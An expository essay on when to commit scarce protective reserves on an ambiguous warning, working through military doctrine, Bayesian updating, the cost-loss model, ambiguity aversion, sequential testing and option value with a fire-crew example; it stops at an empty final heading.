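# When to Commit Protective Resources on an Ambiguous Warning

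## The decision to commit, wait or hedge

Armies, fire services, public health agencies and, in recent years, companies that develop artificial intelligence all have to decide whether to commit protective resources on an ambiguous warning. The problem arises when an organisation cannot protect every place that may need it and receives a warning that may be wrong. For example, a fire service hears of smoke at one end of its area, or a health ministry with a single stockpile of vaccine learns of a cluster of odd cases in one town. An AI developer gets a test result suggesting that a model may have a dangerous ability, and must choose whether to halt the training run before anyone can confirm the result.

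The *reserve* is the protection the organisation has not yet committed. *Commitment* means sending or using that protection in a way that makes it unavailable elsewhere, either temporarily, as when a fire crew answers a false alarm and returns the same evening, or permanently, as when a dose of vaccine is given. A *warning sign* is an observation that is more likely when a threat is real than when it is not, but it can occur in both cases, which makes the decision to commit difficult.

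Two errors are possible. A *false alarm* is a warning sign with no real threat behind it, and responding to it wastes resources. A *miss* is a real threat that does not get an adequate response in time. A miss can happen because no sign appeared, because the people in charge disbelieved the sign, or because the reserve had already gone somewhere else. When protection is scarce, responding to a false alarm in one place therefore raises the chance of a miss in another, so responding to every warning can leave an organisation less safe than sometimes holding back.

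The organisation can commit the reserve, hold it back, or make a *partial commitment*, which means sending some of it or taking a reversible step while the evidence is unclear. Holding back may be a final judgement that the sign is false, but more often the organisation is waiting to learn more. Decision theorists call the benefit of keeping a choice open in this way *option value*. Waiting does harm if the sign is real, because a fire keeps burning while the control room staff decide.

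### Noise, deception and missing probabilities

A warning can be doubtful for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Noise is unintended error by instruments and observers, as when a smoke detector reacts to toast or a tired sentry mistakes a deer for an intruder. These errors come at a fairly steady rate, so an organisation that keeps records can count how often its alarms have been false. Further observations help if they do not share the same fault. A second detector above the same toaster, for example, adds very little.

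Past false-alarm rates are a less reliable guide when the opponent is deceptive. The opponent can produce a warning sign on purpose, as in a *feint*, a move meant to draw the defender's resources away from the main attack, and can also suppress signs of the real attack. The rate of false alarms then depends on how the defender responds, because a defender who always reacts gives the opponent a reason to create more of them. *Offense and Defense* (2019), a U.S. Army manual of basic tactics, includes this difficulty in its definition of the art of tactics, which involves deciding under uncertainty against "a thinking and adaptive enemy".

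For some threats, nobody can state a probability with any confidence. When a warning system is merely noisy, a decision-maker does not know whether a particular alarm is false but does know how often such alarms are. With a new pathogen or a new kind of weapon, even that rate is unknown. Experts can still offer estimates, but these may differ by a factor of a hundred, with no record of past cases to show which is closer. A decision-maker can still ask whether the choice would change across the range of estimates that reasonable people defend. Sometimes it would not, and the decision can be made without resolving the disagreement.

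Real cases combine these kinds of uncertainty. A security team that sees strange traffic on its network has to consider that its sensors may be faulty, that an intruder may have generated the traffic as a distraction, and that the attack may use a method no one has recorded before.

### Why hold anything back

The reason to keep some protection in reserve is uncertainty about what will happen. Milan Vego, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, argues in an article on operational reserves in the Joint Advanced Warfighting School's *Campaigning* (2007) that if a commander could predict the course of a battle precisely, failing to use every available force at the outset would "border on criminality".

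The U.S. Army gives the same reason in FM 3-0, its field manual on operations. Defending commanders cannot usually be strong everywhere, so they leave themselves thin where an attack seems unlikely, and they keep a reserve as a "hedge against uncertainty" in case that estimate is wrong. The rule for its size follows directly: the less a commander knows about the enemy's capabilities and intentions, the larger the reserve. Commanders of brigades and larger formations normally keep back about a quarter of their force. (The quarter comes from the edition of October 2022; Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, noted the release of a successor.)

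Holding a reserve as a hedge matters more to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker chooses where and when to strike, while the defender must wait to recognise the main blow. For this reason the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi, whom Vego cites, thought reserves more valuable in defence. A defender can also form a reserve more easily, because good terrain and prepared positions let a smaller force hold the line, which frees troops for the reserve, as the military historian Shawn Woodford explains in *A Comment On The Importance Of Reserves In Combat*.

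Woodford's example is the German offensive of March 1918. Seventy-four German divisions broke into a British-held sector, advanced up to 40 miles and took more than 75,000 prisoners. The British and French moved reserves to the breach by rail, and by early April the offensive had stopped short of strategic success. The German high command had set aside only three divisions as a reserve for the whole offensive, which Vego judges to be far fewer than it needed. The effect of reserves in a single battle cannot be isolated from everything else that exhausted the attackers, but because the defenders had reserves, they did not have to guess in advance where the line would break.

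A reserve has drawbacks even if it is never used. It weakens the force that meets the first attack, and it needs its own supplies and protection. Vego adds that a commander's belief that he needs a large reserve can be self-fulfilling. If he holds back too many troops, those in front are too few, they get into trouble, and the reserve has to rescue them.

The U.S. Army manual warns that a commander who sends the reserve too soon may have nothing left for a more dangerous situation later, and that one who sends it too late may no longer be able to change the outcome. It tells commanders to begin assembling a new reserve as soon as they have used the old one. Woodford holds that the side that commits its last reserves first gives up the initiative, probably for good. A reader of his article objected that an army can keep the initiative and still lose the battle. At Antietam in September 1862,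 for example, the Union general George McClellan kept some 20,000 men in reserve throughout the battle. Vego counts the result as a tactical defeat by a Confederate force half the size of McClellan's army. The Confederate commander, Robert E. Lee, had used and rebuilt his own reserves several times during the fighting.

### Clausewitz's limit

Not every general wanted a reserve. Frederick the Great kept no significant one in his battles, and Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff from 1891 to 1905, rejected large general reserves because he thought they would never reach the decisive place in time. The most careful account of when a reserve makes sense is an earlier one, in the third book of *On War* by the Prussian officer and theorist Carl von Clausewitz. He distinguishes between using a reserve to prolong and renew a fight and using it to meet unforeseen events.

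Both purposes have a place in tactics, the conduct of a single battle. Clausewitz illustrates the renewal of a fight with an example in which 1,000 men exchange fire with 500, who have another 500 in reserve out of range. The 1,000 fire twice as many shots, but they also stand closer together and so are easier to hit, and he supposes that each side loses 200. Each side then has 800 men, but all 800 on one side are shaken and short of ammunition, while 500 on the other are entirely fresh. He admits that assuming equal losses favours the side with the reserve, and that the 1,000 would probably have driven their opponents back at the start. He thinks calculation cannot settle which side has the advantage, but that almost any experienced officer would prefer the side with the fresh troops.

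That advantage lasts only as long as the disorder of the fight. Once the victors regroup, fresh troops arriving on the losing side get swept along in the retreat, and a day later even a strong reserve cannot turn the defeat into a victory.

The purpose of a reserve that bears on warnings is to meet unforeseen events. Clausewitz argues that a commander needs such a reserve in battle because any wood or fold of ground may hide the enemy. In strategy, which he defines as the use of battles for the purpose of the war, he gives three reasons why the case for a reserve weakens as the scale grows. First, larger measures are harder to conceal. A commander learns the direction of an enemy column only by seeing it, but preparations reveal a river crossing shortly beforehand, and newspapers report the route of an invasion before anyone has fired a shot. Second, larger losses are harder to make good.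 An army's victory can make up for a corps's lost battle, but the greater the defeated part, the less remains to compensate for it. Third, troops who have not fought are not used up, so a strategist has every reason to apply all available forces together. This brings the main result near the beginning of a campaign, when a force in the rear has contributed nothing. Clausewitz concludes that strategic reserves become "always more superfluous, always more useless, always more dangerous" the more general their purpose.

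This argument is a matter of degree. Clausewitz accepts a strategic reserve wherever unforeseen events are imaginable, and says they happen constantly in the defence of a river line. He sets a firm limit only at the engagement that decides the whole outcome, and considers it absurd to hold back a force for use after that. His example is Prussia in 1806. While the war with Napoleon was being decided on the river Saale, 20,000 Prussian troops were quartered around Berlin, too far away to arrive in time, and another 25,000 in East and South Prussia were to be put on a war footing only later. Vego puts the main army under the king at 55,000 men.

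How far this applies outside Clausewitz's own century depends on whether great dangers can be seen coming. He was writing about armies that marched on foot. J. F. C. Fuller, an early advocate of mechanised war, drew the opposite lesson from faster movement: the more the unexpected becomes possible, the stronger the reserves must be. The events of 1914 lend him some support. A gap opened between two German armies on the western front, the British moved into it, and the German command had no operational reserve to close it. The conclusion that large reserves lose their purpose is therefore not true in general. The reasoning behind it applies more widely, because it makes the value of a reserve depend on two conditions that anyone can check. There must still be something unknown that would change where the reserve is sent, and the reserve must be able to get there before the matter is decided.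 A national vaccine store that takes six weeks to distribute fails the second condition against an outbreak that peaks in four, however uncertain the outbreak's location.

### East and West

In an invented example, a control room has ten reserve crews and two districts to protect, East and West. A report of danger comes from East. If the threat is real, the ten crews will prevent 80 units of loss there. Turning out incurs a loss of 8 units whether or not they find anything. Sending them also leaves West without cover, and there is a one in ten chance that West will need them in the meantime. If it does, they would have prevented 80 units of loss there, net of the loss from turning out. Sending them East therefore adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 80 = 8 units.

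What the duty officer lacks is the probability that the threat in East is real, given the report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies it from three other numbers. One is the *prior*, the probability of a real threat before any report came in; here it is 2%. The others describe the report. When a threat is real, a report like this one arrives 90% of the time, and when there is no threat it arrives 10% of the time. The rule divides the probability of a real threat accompanied by a report by the probability of a report from any cause:

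P(threat, given report) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.155

Counting cases gives the same answer with less algebra. Of 1,000 comparable occasions, 20 involve a real threat, and 18 of those produce a report. The other 980 involve none, but a tenth of them, 98, produce a report anyway. The control room thus receives 116 reports, and 18 of them are true. (On the remaining two occasions the threat is real and no report comes at all.)

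A report that arrives in 90% of real cases can be much less than 90% likely to be true, because there are many quiet occasions on which a false report can arise. The report changes the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the threat is real than if it is not. Here the ratio is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, which is again a probability of 15.5%.

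Different kinds of doubt affect different parts of this calculation. The 10% false-alarm rate already accounts for noise. If an opponent can manufacture reports, that rate becomes unreliable, because it comes from a period when nobody was manufacturing them. Where nobody can state the probabilities, the 2% prior is often the weakest number, and the result is sensitive to it. The same report leads to a probability of about 4% if the prior is 0.5%, and 50% if the prior is 10%.

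On the given figures, the report raises the probability of a real threat in East nearly eightfold, to 15.5%, so the report is still far more likely to be false than true. Whether 15.5% is enough to send the crews depends on the *action threshold*, the probability of a real threat above which committing is better than holding back. This threshold depends on the 80 units at stake in East and the costs of sending the crews there.

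## How likely the threat must be before committing pays

Suppose first that the ten crews have no other use. The only loss from sending them East is then the 8 units lost by turning out. Keeping them at the station loses nothing if the report is false and 80 units if it is true, so the average loss is 80p units, where p is the probability of a real threat. Sending them gives the smaller average loss when 80p exceeds 8, or when p is above 10%. The report has raised p to 15.5%, so the crews should go.

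### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists call this comparison the cost-loss model and use it to study decisions about whether to act on a forecast, such as whether a council should grit its roads tonight or risk ice in the morning. If protection costs C and prevents a loss L, the action threshold is C/L. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* (2003) traces the model to work by Anders Ångström in 1922 and derives the threshold as above, because users pay C every time they act, but unprotected users suffer L only when the event happens.

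Thresholds in practice can be very low. Richardson lists estimates of C/L from earlier studies: 0.125 for gritting roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. All these users would act on a warning with a 15.5% chance of being true. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather forecasting system, describes a user's decision problem by C/L alone, with users ranging from those who act on a small probability of severe weather to those who wait for a confident forecast. They can agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probability estimates, gives the example of an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty. Sending it for review pays if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

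L is the loss that protection can prevent, which may be much less than the total loss. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) separates this preventable loss from the loss that happens anyway. A fire that would destroy 200 units of property has the same threshold as one that would destroy 80, if the crews can save 80 units in either case. If they would arrive late and save only 10, the threshold rises to 8/10, or 80%. If they would save less than 8, no probability is high enough to justify sending them. The model therefore reflects Clausewitz's requirement that a reserve be able to arrive in time, because arriving late makes L small.

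The threshold also assumes that the probability is calibrated, meaning that events to which forecasters give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which an event happens only 40% of the time when half of a set of weather simulations predict it. Forecasters with a record of past cases can correct the error by reading 50% as 40%. A control room without records of which reports proved true cannot make this correction. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives C/L as the optimal threshold only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and tests a range of thresholds instead of adopting C/L as an operating rule.

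### What West adds to the cost

Leaving West without cover adds an expected loss of 8 units. This raises the expected loss from 8 units to 16 if the crews are sent, and the threshold becomes 16/80, or 20%. At a 15.5% chance of danger in East, holding the crews back loses 12.4 units on average. That is less than 16, so the officer should now hold them back, although the danger in East hasn't changed. With these figures, the threshold is 10% plus the chance that West will need the crews, so the officer should send them on this report only if that chance is below about 5.5%.

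An officer with one set of crews may ignore a report that a neighbouring service with two sets would answer at once, even if both services have the same information and the same attitude to risk. An observer in East, who sees only the failure to respond, might well call the officer timid. More crews would change what the officer does, but an order to be bolder would raise the service's average losses. Anyone investigating a failure to respond therefore has to ask what else the reserve was protecting at the time.

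The cost-loss model minimises average loss over many occasions, but Richardson shows that the threshold is lower for someone who especially fears a large loss. If a person is indifferent between a certain loss of 16 and a one in ten chance of losing 80, that person's threshold is 10% instead of the model's 20%. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way. This approach also helps with losses that have no price, such as loss of life, which Zhu and colleagues give as a limitation of the model. Instead of putting a sum on each outcome, the decision-maker only needs to say which gambles between the best and worst outcomes would be acceptable in exchange for it.

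Aversion to risk normally favours protection, but less strongly when protecting one place exposes another. In the example, half of the 16 units is the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing 80 in West. An officer who cared only about avoiding a large loss would send the crews, because such a loss is more likely in East (15.5%) than in West (10%). If West's chance were 16%, the same officer would keep them at the station.

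### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how observers tell signals from noise, leads to the same decision by asking how strong the evidence must be. The answer is a required likelihood ratio:

required ratio = prior odds against a threat × (cost of a false alarm / net gain from a hit)

A *hit* is a response to a real threat. Its net gain is the loss prevented minus the cost of responding, or 80 − 16 = 64 units when West counts. The prior odds against a threat are 49 to 1.

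With West counted: 49 × 16/64 = 12.25

Without West: 49 × 8/72 ≈ 5.4

The report from East has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is high enough to justify sending crews who have no other use, but not crews who are also guarding West. This formula includes the prior because the likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence. The final probability already includes the prior, so an officer who uses it can set the decision threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms alone, as Keith and Mason (2002) found in *The value in probabilities for aerodrome forecasts*.

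The theory also separates an observer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a real threat from no threat, from the observer's *criterion*, the amount of evidence required before raising an alarm. A sentry may report fainter sounds in wartime than in peacetime without hearing any better. His criterion has fallen, so he misses fewer intruders but raises more false alarms over animals such as deer.

Suppose the reports from East come from a smoke sensor. Its readings follow a bell curve when there is no fire and a second curve of the same width, centred higher, when there is one. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% put the centres of the curves about 2.6 standard deviations apart. This distance measures the sensor's sensitivity, and staff cannot change it by adjusting the alarm threshold.

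At the present alarm level, 1,000 occasions bring 18 hits, 2 misses and 98 false alarms. If the crews answer all 116 alarms, the total loss is 116 × 16 + 2 × 80 = 2,016 units, which is worse than the 1,600 units lost by ignoring every alarm. If the staff raise the alarm level until a reading exactly at that level has a likelihood ratio of 12.25, there are about 12 hits, 8 misses and 12 false alarms, and the total loss falls to about 1,000 units. The change adds six misses but removes 86 false alarms, which is a good trade while West needs cover. The service needs a better sensor or a second, independent sign to reduce both errors at once.

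In other settings the best criterion is much lower. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of fog at airports, which is so costly to miss that forecasters may be justified in predicting it too often, even if this causes many false alarms.

Whoever sets the alarm level makes part of the decision for everyone who relies on the alarm. Richardson found that a single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead could give users with a C/L of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to those above 0.6 or below 0.2. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could apply their own threshold. No fixed alarm level suits the control room every day either, because its threshold is 10% when other crews cover West and 20% when none do. It therefore has a similar reason to ask for the sensor's reading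 as well as the alarm.

### When nobody can state the probability

These calculations need a single value for p. Suppose instead that experts disagree about how common real threats are, and that their estimates of p after the report run from 5% to 30%. The 20% threshold lies inside this range, so sending is better under some estimates and holding is better under others. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" only if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the range, so neither sending nor holding qualifies here.

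One response is to average over the disagreement. Katz and Ehrendorfer (2004), in *Bayesian approach to decision making using ensemble weather forecasts*, point out that forecast users usually ignore the uncertainty in a probability estimated from a limited number of simulations, and that Bayesian methods can account for it. An officer who gives equal weight to every value from 5% to 30% gets an average of 17.5% and holds the crews back. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of using a single probability. He set out conditions for rational choice and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if every event had a definite probability.

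Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that break these conditions. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? Which would you choose if a yellow ball also won you the $100 either way?

Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black. In the second case, yellow wins under either bet, so the bets differ only in whether red or black also wins, and choosing "black or yellow" implies that black is more likely. Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

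Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, so they are poor evidence of how common the pattern is. More strikingly, many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he had shown them the contradiction. Ellsberg called what troubled them *ambiguity*, meaning that the information behind a probability is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. Many would accept somewhat worse odds to avoid it: they still preferred red to yellow after one red ball was removed, but would switch if red became unlikely enough. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a later survey, calls such behaviour ubiquitous in the real world.

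### Maxmin and minimax regret

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1986 working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published as a journal article in 1989, turned this aversion into a precise rule. The decision-maker considers a set of possible probabilities, works out the expected result of each action under every one of them, and chooses the action whose worst expected result is best. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of winning could be as low as zero with black and as low as one third with "red or yellow", so the rule leads to both of the common choices.

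Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, but uncertainty aversion is not. It requires that mixing two equally good options never makes a person worse off. Mixing can help by removing ambiguity. Someone who lets a fair coin choose between black and yellow has exactly a one in three chance of winning, whatever is in the urn.

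*Minimax regret*, which Savage discussed as an alternative for cases without probabilities, compares each action with the best one available. The regret of an action at a given probability is the extra loss it brings compared with the action that would have been best at that probability. The decision-maker chooses the action with the smallest worst regret. With West counted, the two rules give opposite answers:

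| | Expected loss if p is 5% | Expected loss if p is 30% | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the crews | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Hold them back | 4 | 24 | 24 | 8 |

Under maxmin the officer sends the crews, because the worst loss is 16 units if they are sent and 24 if they are held back. Under minimax regret the officer holds them back, because sending them loses 12 units more than holding them back when the probability is 5%, while holding them back loses only 8 units more than sending them when it is 30%.

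The difference arises because the officer compares the threshold with the top of the range, 30%, under maxmin, but with the midpoint, 17.5%, under minimax regret. This holds whenever the threshold lies inside the range, as it does here. Minimax regret therefore leads the officer to the same choice as averaging the range with equal weights.

The case for maxmin is that it protects people who have good reason to distrust their own estimates. Ellsberg imagines a cautious decision-maker who would rely on a best guess when betting pennies but wants to know the worst reasonable expectation when the stakes are high. Ellsberg's imagined critic replies that this counts the worst possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. Ellsberg himself thought maxmin alone discards too much, since it ignores evidence about which probabilities in the range are more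 credible. In the control room, one expert who raises the top of the range from 19% to 21% would reverse the decision, even if nine colleagues thought 5% far more likely. This makes maxmin hard to defend when the limits of the range are guesses.

Minimax regret treats wasted commitments and missed threats alike, which suits an organisation whose reserve has other uses. Ellsberg also notes that it satisfies Savage's *sure-thing principle*, by which outcomes that two actions share should not affect the choice between them. It therefore cannot explain the choices people make with his urn, which violate the principle. Its main fault, which he also mentions, is that it does not rank actions consistently, so an option that nobody takes can change the choice between two others.

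In the example, suppose a neighbouring service offers to lend equally capable crews, free if the threat is real and for 17 units if it is not. At a probability of 30%, the expected loss from borrowing is 11.9 units, so the worst regret from holding back rises from 8 to 12.1. The worst regret from borrowing is 12.15, and that from sending the officer's own crews is still 12. Sending his own crews now has the lowest worst regret by a small margin, so the offer changes his decision from holding back to sending them, even though he does not accept it.

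Ellsberg proposed a compromise between the best estimate and the worst case. The decision-maker gives the best estimate a weight ρ between 0 and 1, depending on how much he trusts it, and gives the worst reasonable case the remaining weight. Suppose the officer's best estimate is still 15.5% and the worst reasonable case is 30%. The weighted average is above the 20% threshold if ρ is less than about 0.69, and the officer then sends the crews. No theorem determines ρ, but this rule makes better use of the evidence than using the best estimate or the worst case alone. It also lets two officers who disagree find out whether they differ about the danger or about how much to trust the estimate.

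### The precautionary principle

Under a form of the precautionary principle common in environmental policy, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. This is consistent with the cost-loss model, in which a threat that is probably not real can still justify action. The principle adds a rule about the burden of proof, under which people who want to wait cannot rest their case on the absence of proof. It also draws attention to irreversible harm, which is easy to undervalue in a calculation that leaves out the later choices such harm removes.

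Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require protection whenever serious harm is possible, which amounts to an action threshold close to zero. If serious harm is possible in both East and West, an organisation with only one reserve cannot follow this rule, because it would have to send its crews to East and also keep them in West.

Maxmin is a more exact form of precaution, but it runs into similar trouble. In the earlier calculation, the officer knew that West had a 10% chance of needing the crews. If that chance, like East's, could instead be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the worst expected loss is 8 + 0.3 × 80 = 32 units from sending the crews and 24 from holding them back, so under maxmin the crews now stay at the station. The cautious choice has changed because the officer is less certain about West.

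People may overlook the second danger because it is part of a familiar arrangement. Ellsberg warned that a rule penalising ambiguity may favour current strategies, "even perhaps at high risk", over new ones whose consequences are harder to estimate. A service could defend either sending crews to every alarm or never moving them as precautionary, depending on which seems normal.

The principle is most useful when protecting against one danger does little to increase another. This may be the case when an AI developer applies stricter safeguards to a model because tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. But the officer with ten crews increases the danger in one area by protecting the other, and so has to estimate the danger in West as carefully as the danger in East.

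## When waiting for more evidence pays

So far, the officer with ten crews has had to choose between sending them and holding them back for good. The officer could also wait for more evidence, but the danger may do damage in the meantime.

The crews stayed at the station because the 15.5% chance of a real threat in East was below the 20% threshold. Suppose a second sensor will report in an hour. It is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first one's. If it reports danger, the odds of a real threat rise ninefold again, from 9:49 to 81:49, or about 62%. If it reports nothing, the odds fall ninefold, because a sensor this accurate reports nothing 10% of the time when there is a threat and 90% of the time when there isn't. The odds are then 1:49, or 2%, the same as before any report.

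So the officer will send the crews if and only if the second report comes. By then, the crews may be able to save fewer than 80 units. If they can still save S units, sending them is worthwhile when 0.62 × S exceeds the 16-unit loss from sending them, which requires S to be at least about 26. Below that, the officer would not send the crews whatever the second sensor reported, so there is no point in waiting for it. If the crews could still save all 80 units, waiting would cut the average loss from 12.4 units to 4.8.

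These figures depend heavily on the second sensor being independent. Suppose half the time, whatever fools the first sensor also fools the second. A second report then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and raises the probability to about 25%. At least 64 of the 80 units would have to remain within reach.

Waiting is harder to justify when the officer would otherwise send the crews at once. Suppose the threat is 30% likely to be real, and a police patrol will find out within an hour whether it is. Sending the crews now loses 16 units whether or not the threat is real. Waiting loses nothing if the patrol finds a false alarm. If it finds a fire, the crews go late, and the loss is 16 units plus D, the damage done during the hour. The average loss from waiting is therefore 0.3 × (16 + D), which is less than 16 only if D is below about 37, meaning that more than about 43 of the 80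 units survive the hour. If the officer waits the hour for a second sensor reading instead of a patrol, about 50 units have to survive, because the sensor can miss a real fire or confirm a false one.

The same comparison gives an action threshold for anyone who can wait for a definite answer. Sending at once is better when the probability of a threat is above

16 / (16 + D)

The threshold is 80% if the hour's delay costs 4 units, 44% if it costs 20, and 20% if it costs 64. It goes no lower at higher costs, because crews who arrive after such a delay save less than they cost, so the officer is choosing between committing now and never. An officer who will learn more soon should usually require a higher probability before committing than the 20% that is right for one who will learn nothing more in time.

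### Wald's sequential test

The officer in these examples knows when the next piece of evidence is due. More often, signs arrive one after another, and after each one someone has to judge whether there is enough evidence to decide. The statistician Abraham Wald gave the standard rule for this in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes the method as accumulating cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide, with the investigator choosing the acceptable risk of each wrong decision.

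Say the control room will accept a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when there is no threat, and a miss on 10% of the occasions when there is one. These two rates fix two boundaries:

upper boundary = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

lower boundary = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

The officer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. If the score reaches 18 or more, he stops and treats the threat as real. If it falls to 0.105 or less, he stops and treats the threat as false. Otherwise, he waits for the next observation.

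The reason for the figure of 18 is simple. Any series of observations that takes the total to 18 is at least 18 times as probable with a threat as without one. If the test ends at the upper boundary in 90% of real cases, it can end there in no more than 90/18, or 5%, of quiet ones. The lower boundary follows in the same way. (Both figures are approximate, because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it.)

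With the control room's sensors, each report of danger multiplies the total by 9 and each clear reading divides it by 9. After the first report from East the total is 9, so the officer waits. If the second sensor also reports danger, the total rises to 81 and he acts. If it finds nothing, the two readings cancel and the total returns to 1. If the first reading is clear, the total falls to 0.111, just above the lower boundary, so he waits then too. In effect, he stops when one kind of reading leads the other by two. This rule is wrong about 1.2% of the time, well below the chosen error rates, and takes 2.4 readings on average. A rule that always takes three readings and follows the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

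Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, whether or not the threat is real, no test with error rates as low as a sequential test's needs fewer observations on average. A sequential test saves observations in easy cases, where the officer can stop early.

The method also suits evidence that builds up over years. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that it could give early warning of doctors with abnormal results. It could have flagged Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, well before investigators identified him.

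With a prior of 2%, a cumulative likelihood ratio of exactly 18 still means only a 27% chance of a real threat. A more serious problem for anyone guarding against fire or attack is that Wald's test is designed to reduce the number of observations, and it treats the delay from each one as equally harmful whether or not the threat is real. An hour's delay in the control room may do great harm if there is a fire but very little if the alarm is false.

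### Quickest detection

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied a problem that takes this difference into account. A threat begins at some unknown moment, perhaps before the watch starts and perhaps long afterwards. The observer sees a noisy signal that starts to drift once the threat has begun, and must choose when to raise the alarm. Bayraktar, Ekström and Guo (2021), in *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations*, give the quantity to minimise in its classical form:

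probability of an alarm before the threat begins + c × expected delay after it begins

Here c is the harm from one unit of delay, measured in false alarms. If c is 0.1 per hour, a ten-hour delay is as bad as one false alarm.

The best rule is to update the probability that the threat has begun as the signal comes in, and to raise the alarm when that probability first crosses a fixed boundary. The position of the boundary is easiest to see when the observer has no more data to come. Call the probability π, and let threats that have not yet begun do so at a rate λ. A further minute of waiting makes a false alarm less likely, because the threat may begin in that minute, and this gain is proportional to λ(1 − π). It also adds a minute of delay if the threat has already begun, at a cost proportional to cπ. Waiting stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at

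π = λ / (λ + c)

If a threat begins after ten hours on average, λ is 0.1 per hour. The boundary is then 50% when c is 0.1, 20% when c is 0.4 and 10% when c is 0.9. New data raise the boundary because waiting then also brings information, but the boundary still falls as delay becomes more harmful.

Some organisations can't quantify the harm from delay but do know what chance of a false alarm they can tolerate. For them, Sezer (2010), in *On the Wiener Disorder Problem*, solves a version of the detection problem that minimises delay while capping the chance of a false alarm. The observer in this version also sees the shocks that might have caused the change, such as an earthquake that may have damaged a bridge. Seeing them can greatly improve detection, because the observer has no reason to suspect new damage when nothing has shaken the bridge.

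Gathering evidence may itself be burdensome. Bayraktar and colleagues penalize each observation, so their observer must decide when to look next as well as when to act. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2016) applies a similar idea to hospital patients whose condition may suddenly get worse. Its model penalizes each test, delay and both kinds of wrong prediction, and adds a further penalty if the emergency comes before any decision. After each test, the model sets the time of the next one by balancing how much a new result is likely to change the doctor's mind against the chance that the patient will collapse first.

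In this model, belief in the threat tends to fall as time passes without an emergency. *Finite Horizon Decision Timing with Partially Observable Poisson Processes* (Ludkovski and Sezer, 2011) studies decisions that someone must make within a fixed window while news arrives in discrete pieces. It likewise notes that an absence of news is informative. This inference is sound, but how strong it is depends on what a real threat would have done by now. A quiet hour is good evidence against a fire but almost none against an arsonist who plans to strike next week, so an officer who relaxes at the same rate in both cases will underestimate the threat from the arsonist.

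### Option value and the irreversibility effect

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the value of waiting by asking how a planner should treat a development that would permanently destroy a natural area. Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 100, and the valley it would flood is worth either 40 or 140, with equal chances. The valley is worth 90 on average, so building now gains 10 on average. If a study will reveal the true value within a year, a planner who waits for it can choose to build only if the valley is worth 40, which gains 60 half of the time, or 30 on average. Waiting is better unless the year's delay costs more than 20.

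A planner who simply treats the valley as worth 90 will miss this and build too soon. The prospect of learning more is a reason to avoid irreversible steps, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. The reason would disappear if the dam could be removed at no cost, or if nobody was going to do the study.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the argument to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared the chance to invest to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds a factory gives up the option to build later with better information. The value of that option is part of the cost of building, so the firm should go ahead only if the project would earn more than its ordinary costs. The required margin grows with uncertainty.

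The officer's decision at 30% is an example. Sending the crews loses 16 units on average and never sending them loses 24, so sending passes the ordinary test by 8 units. If waiting an hour adds 20 units of loss and brings a definite answer, waiting loses 0.3 × 36, or 10.8 units. An officer who compares only sending and not sending would commit the crews and give up 5.2 units of option value. The officer would give up less if they could reverse the commitment with little loss.

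### When the harm is irreversible too

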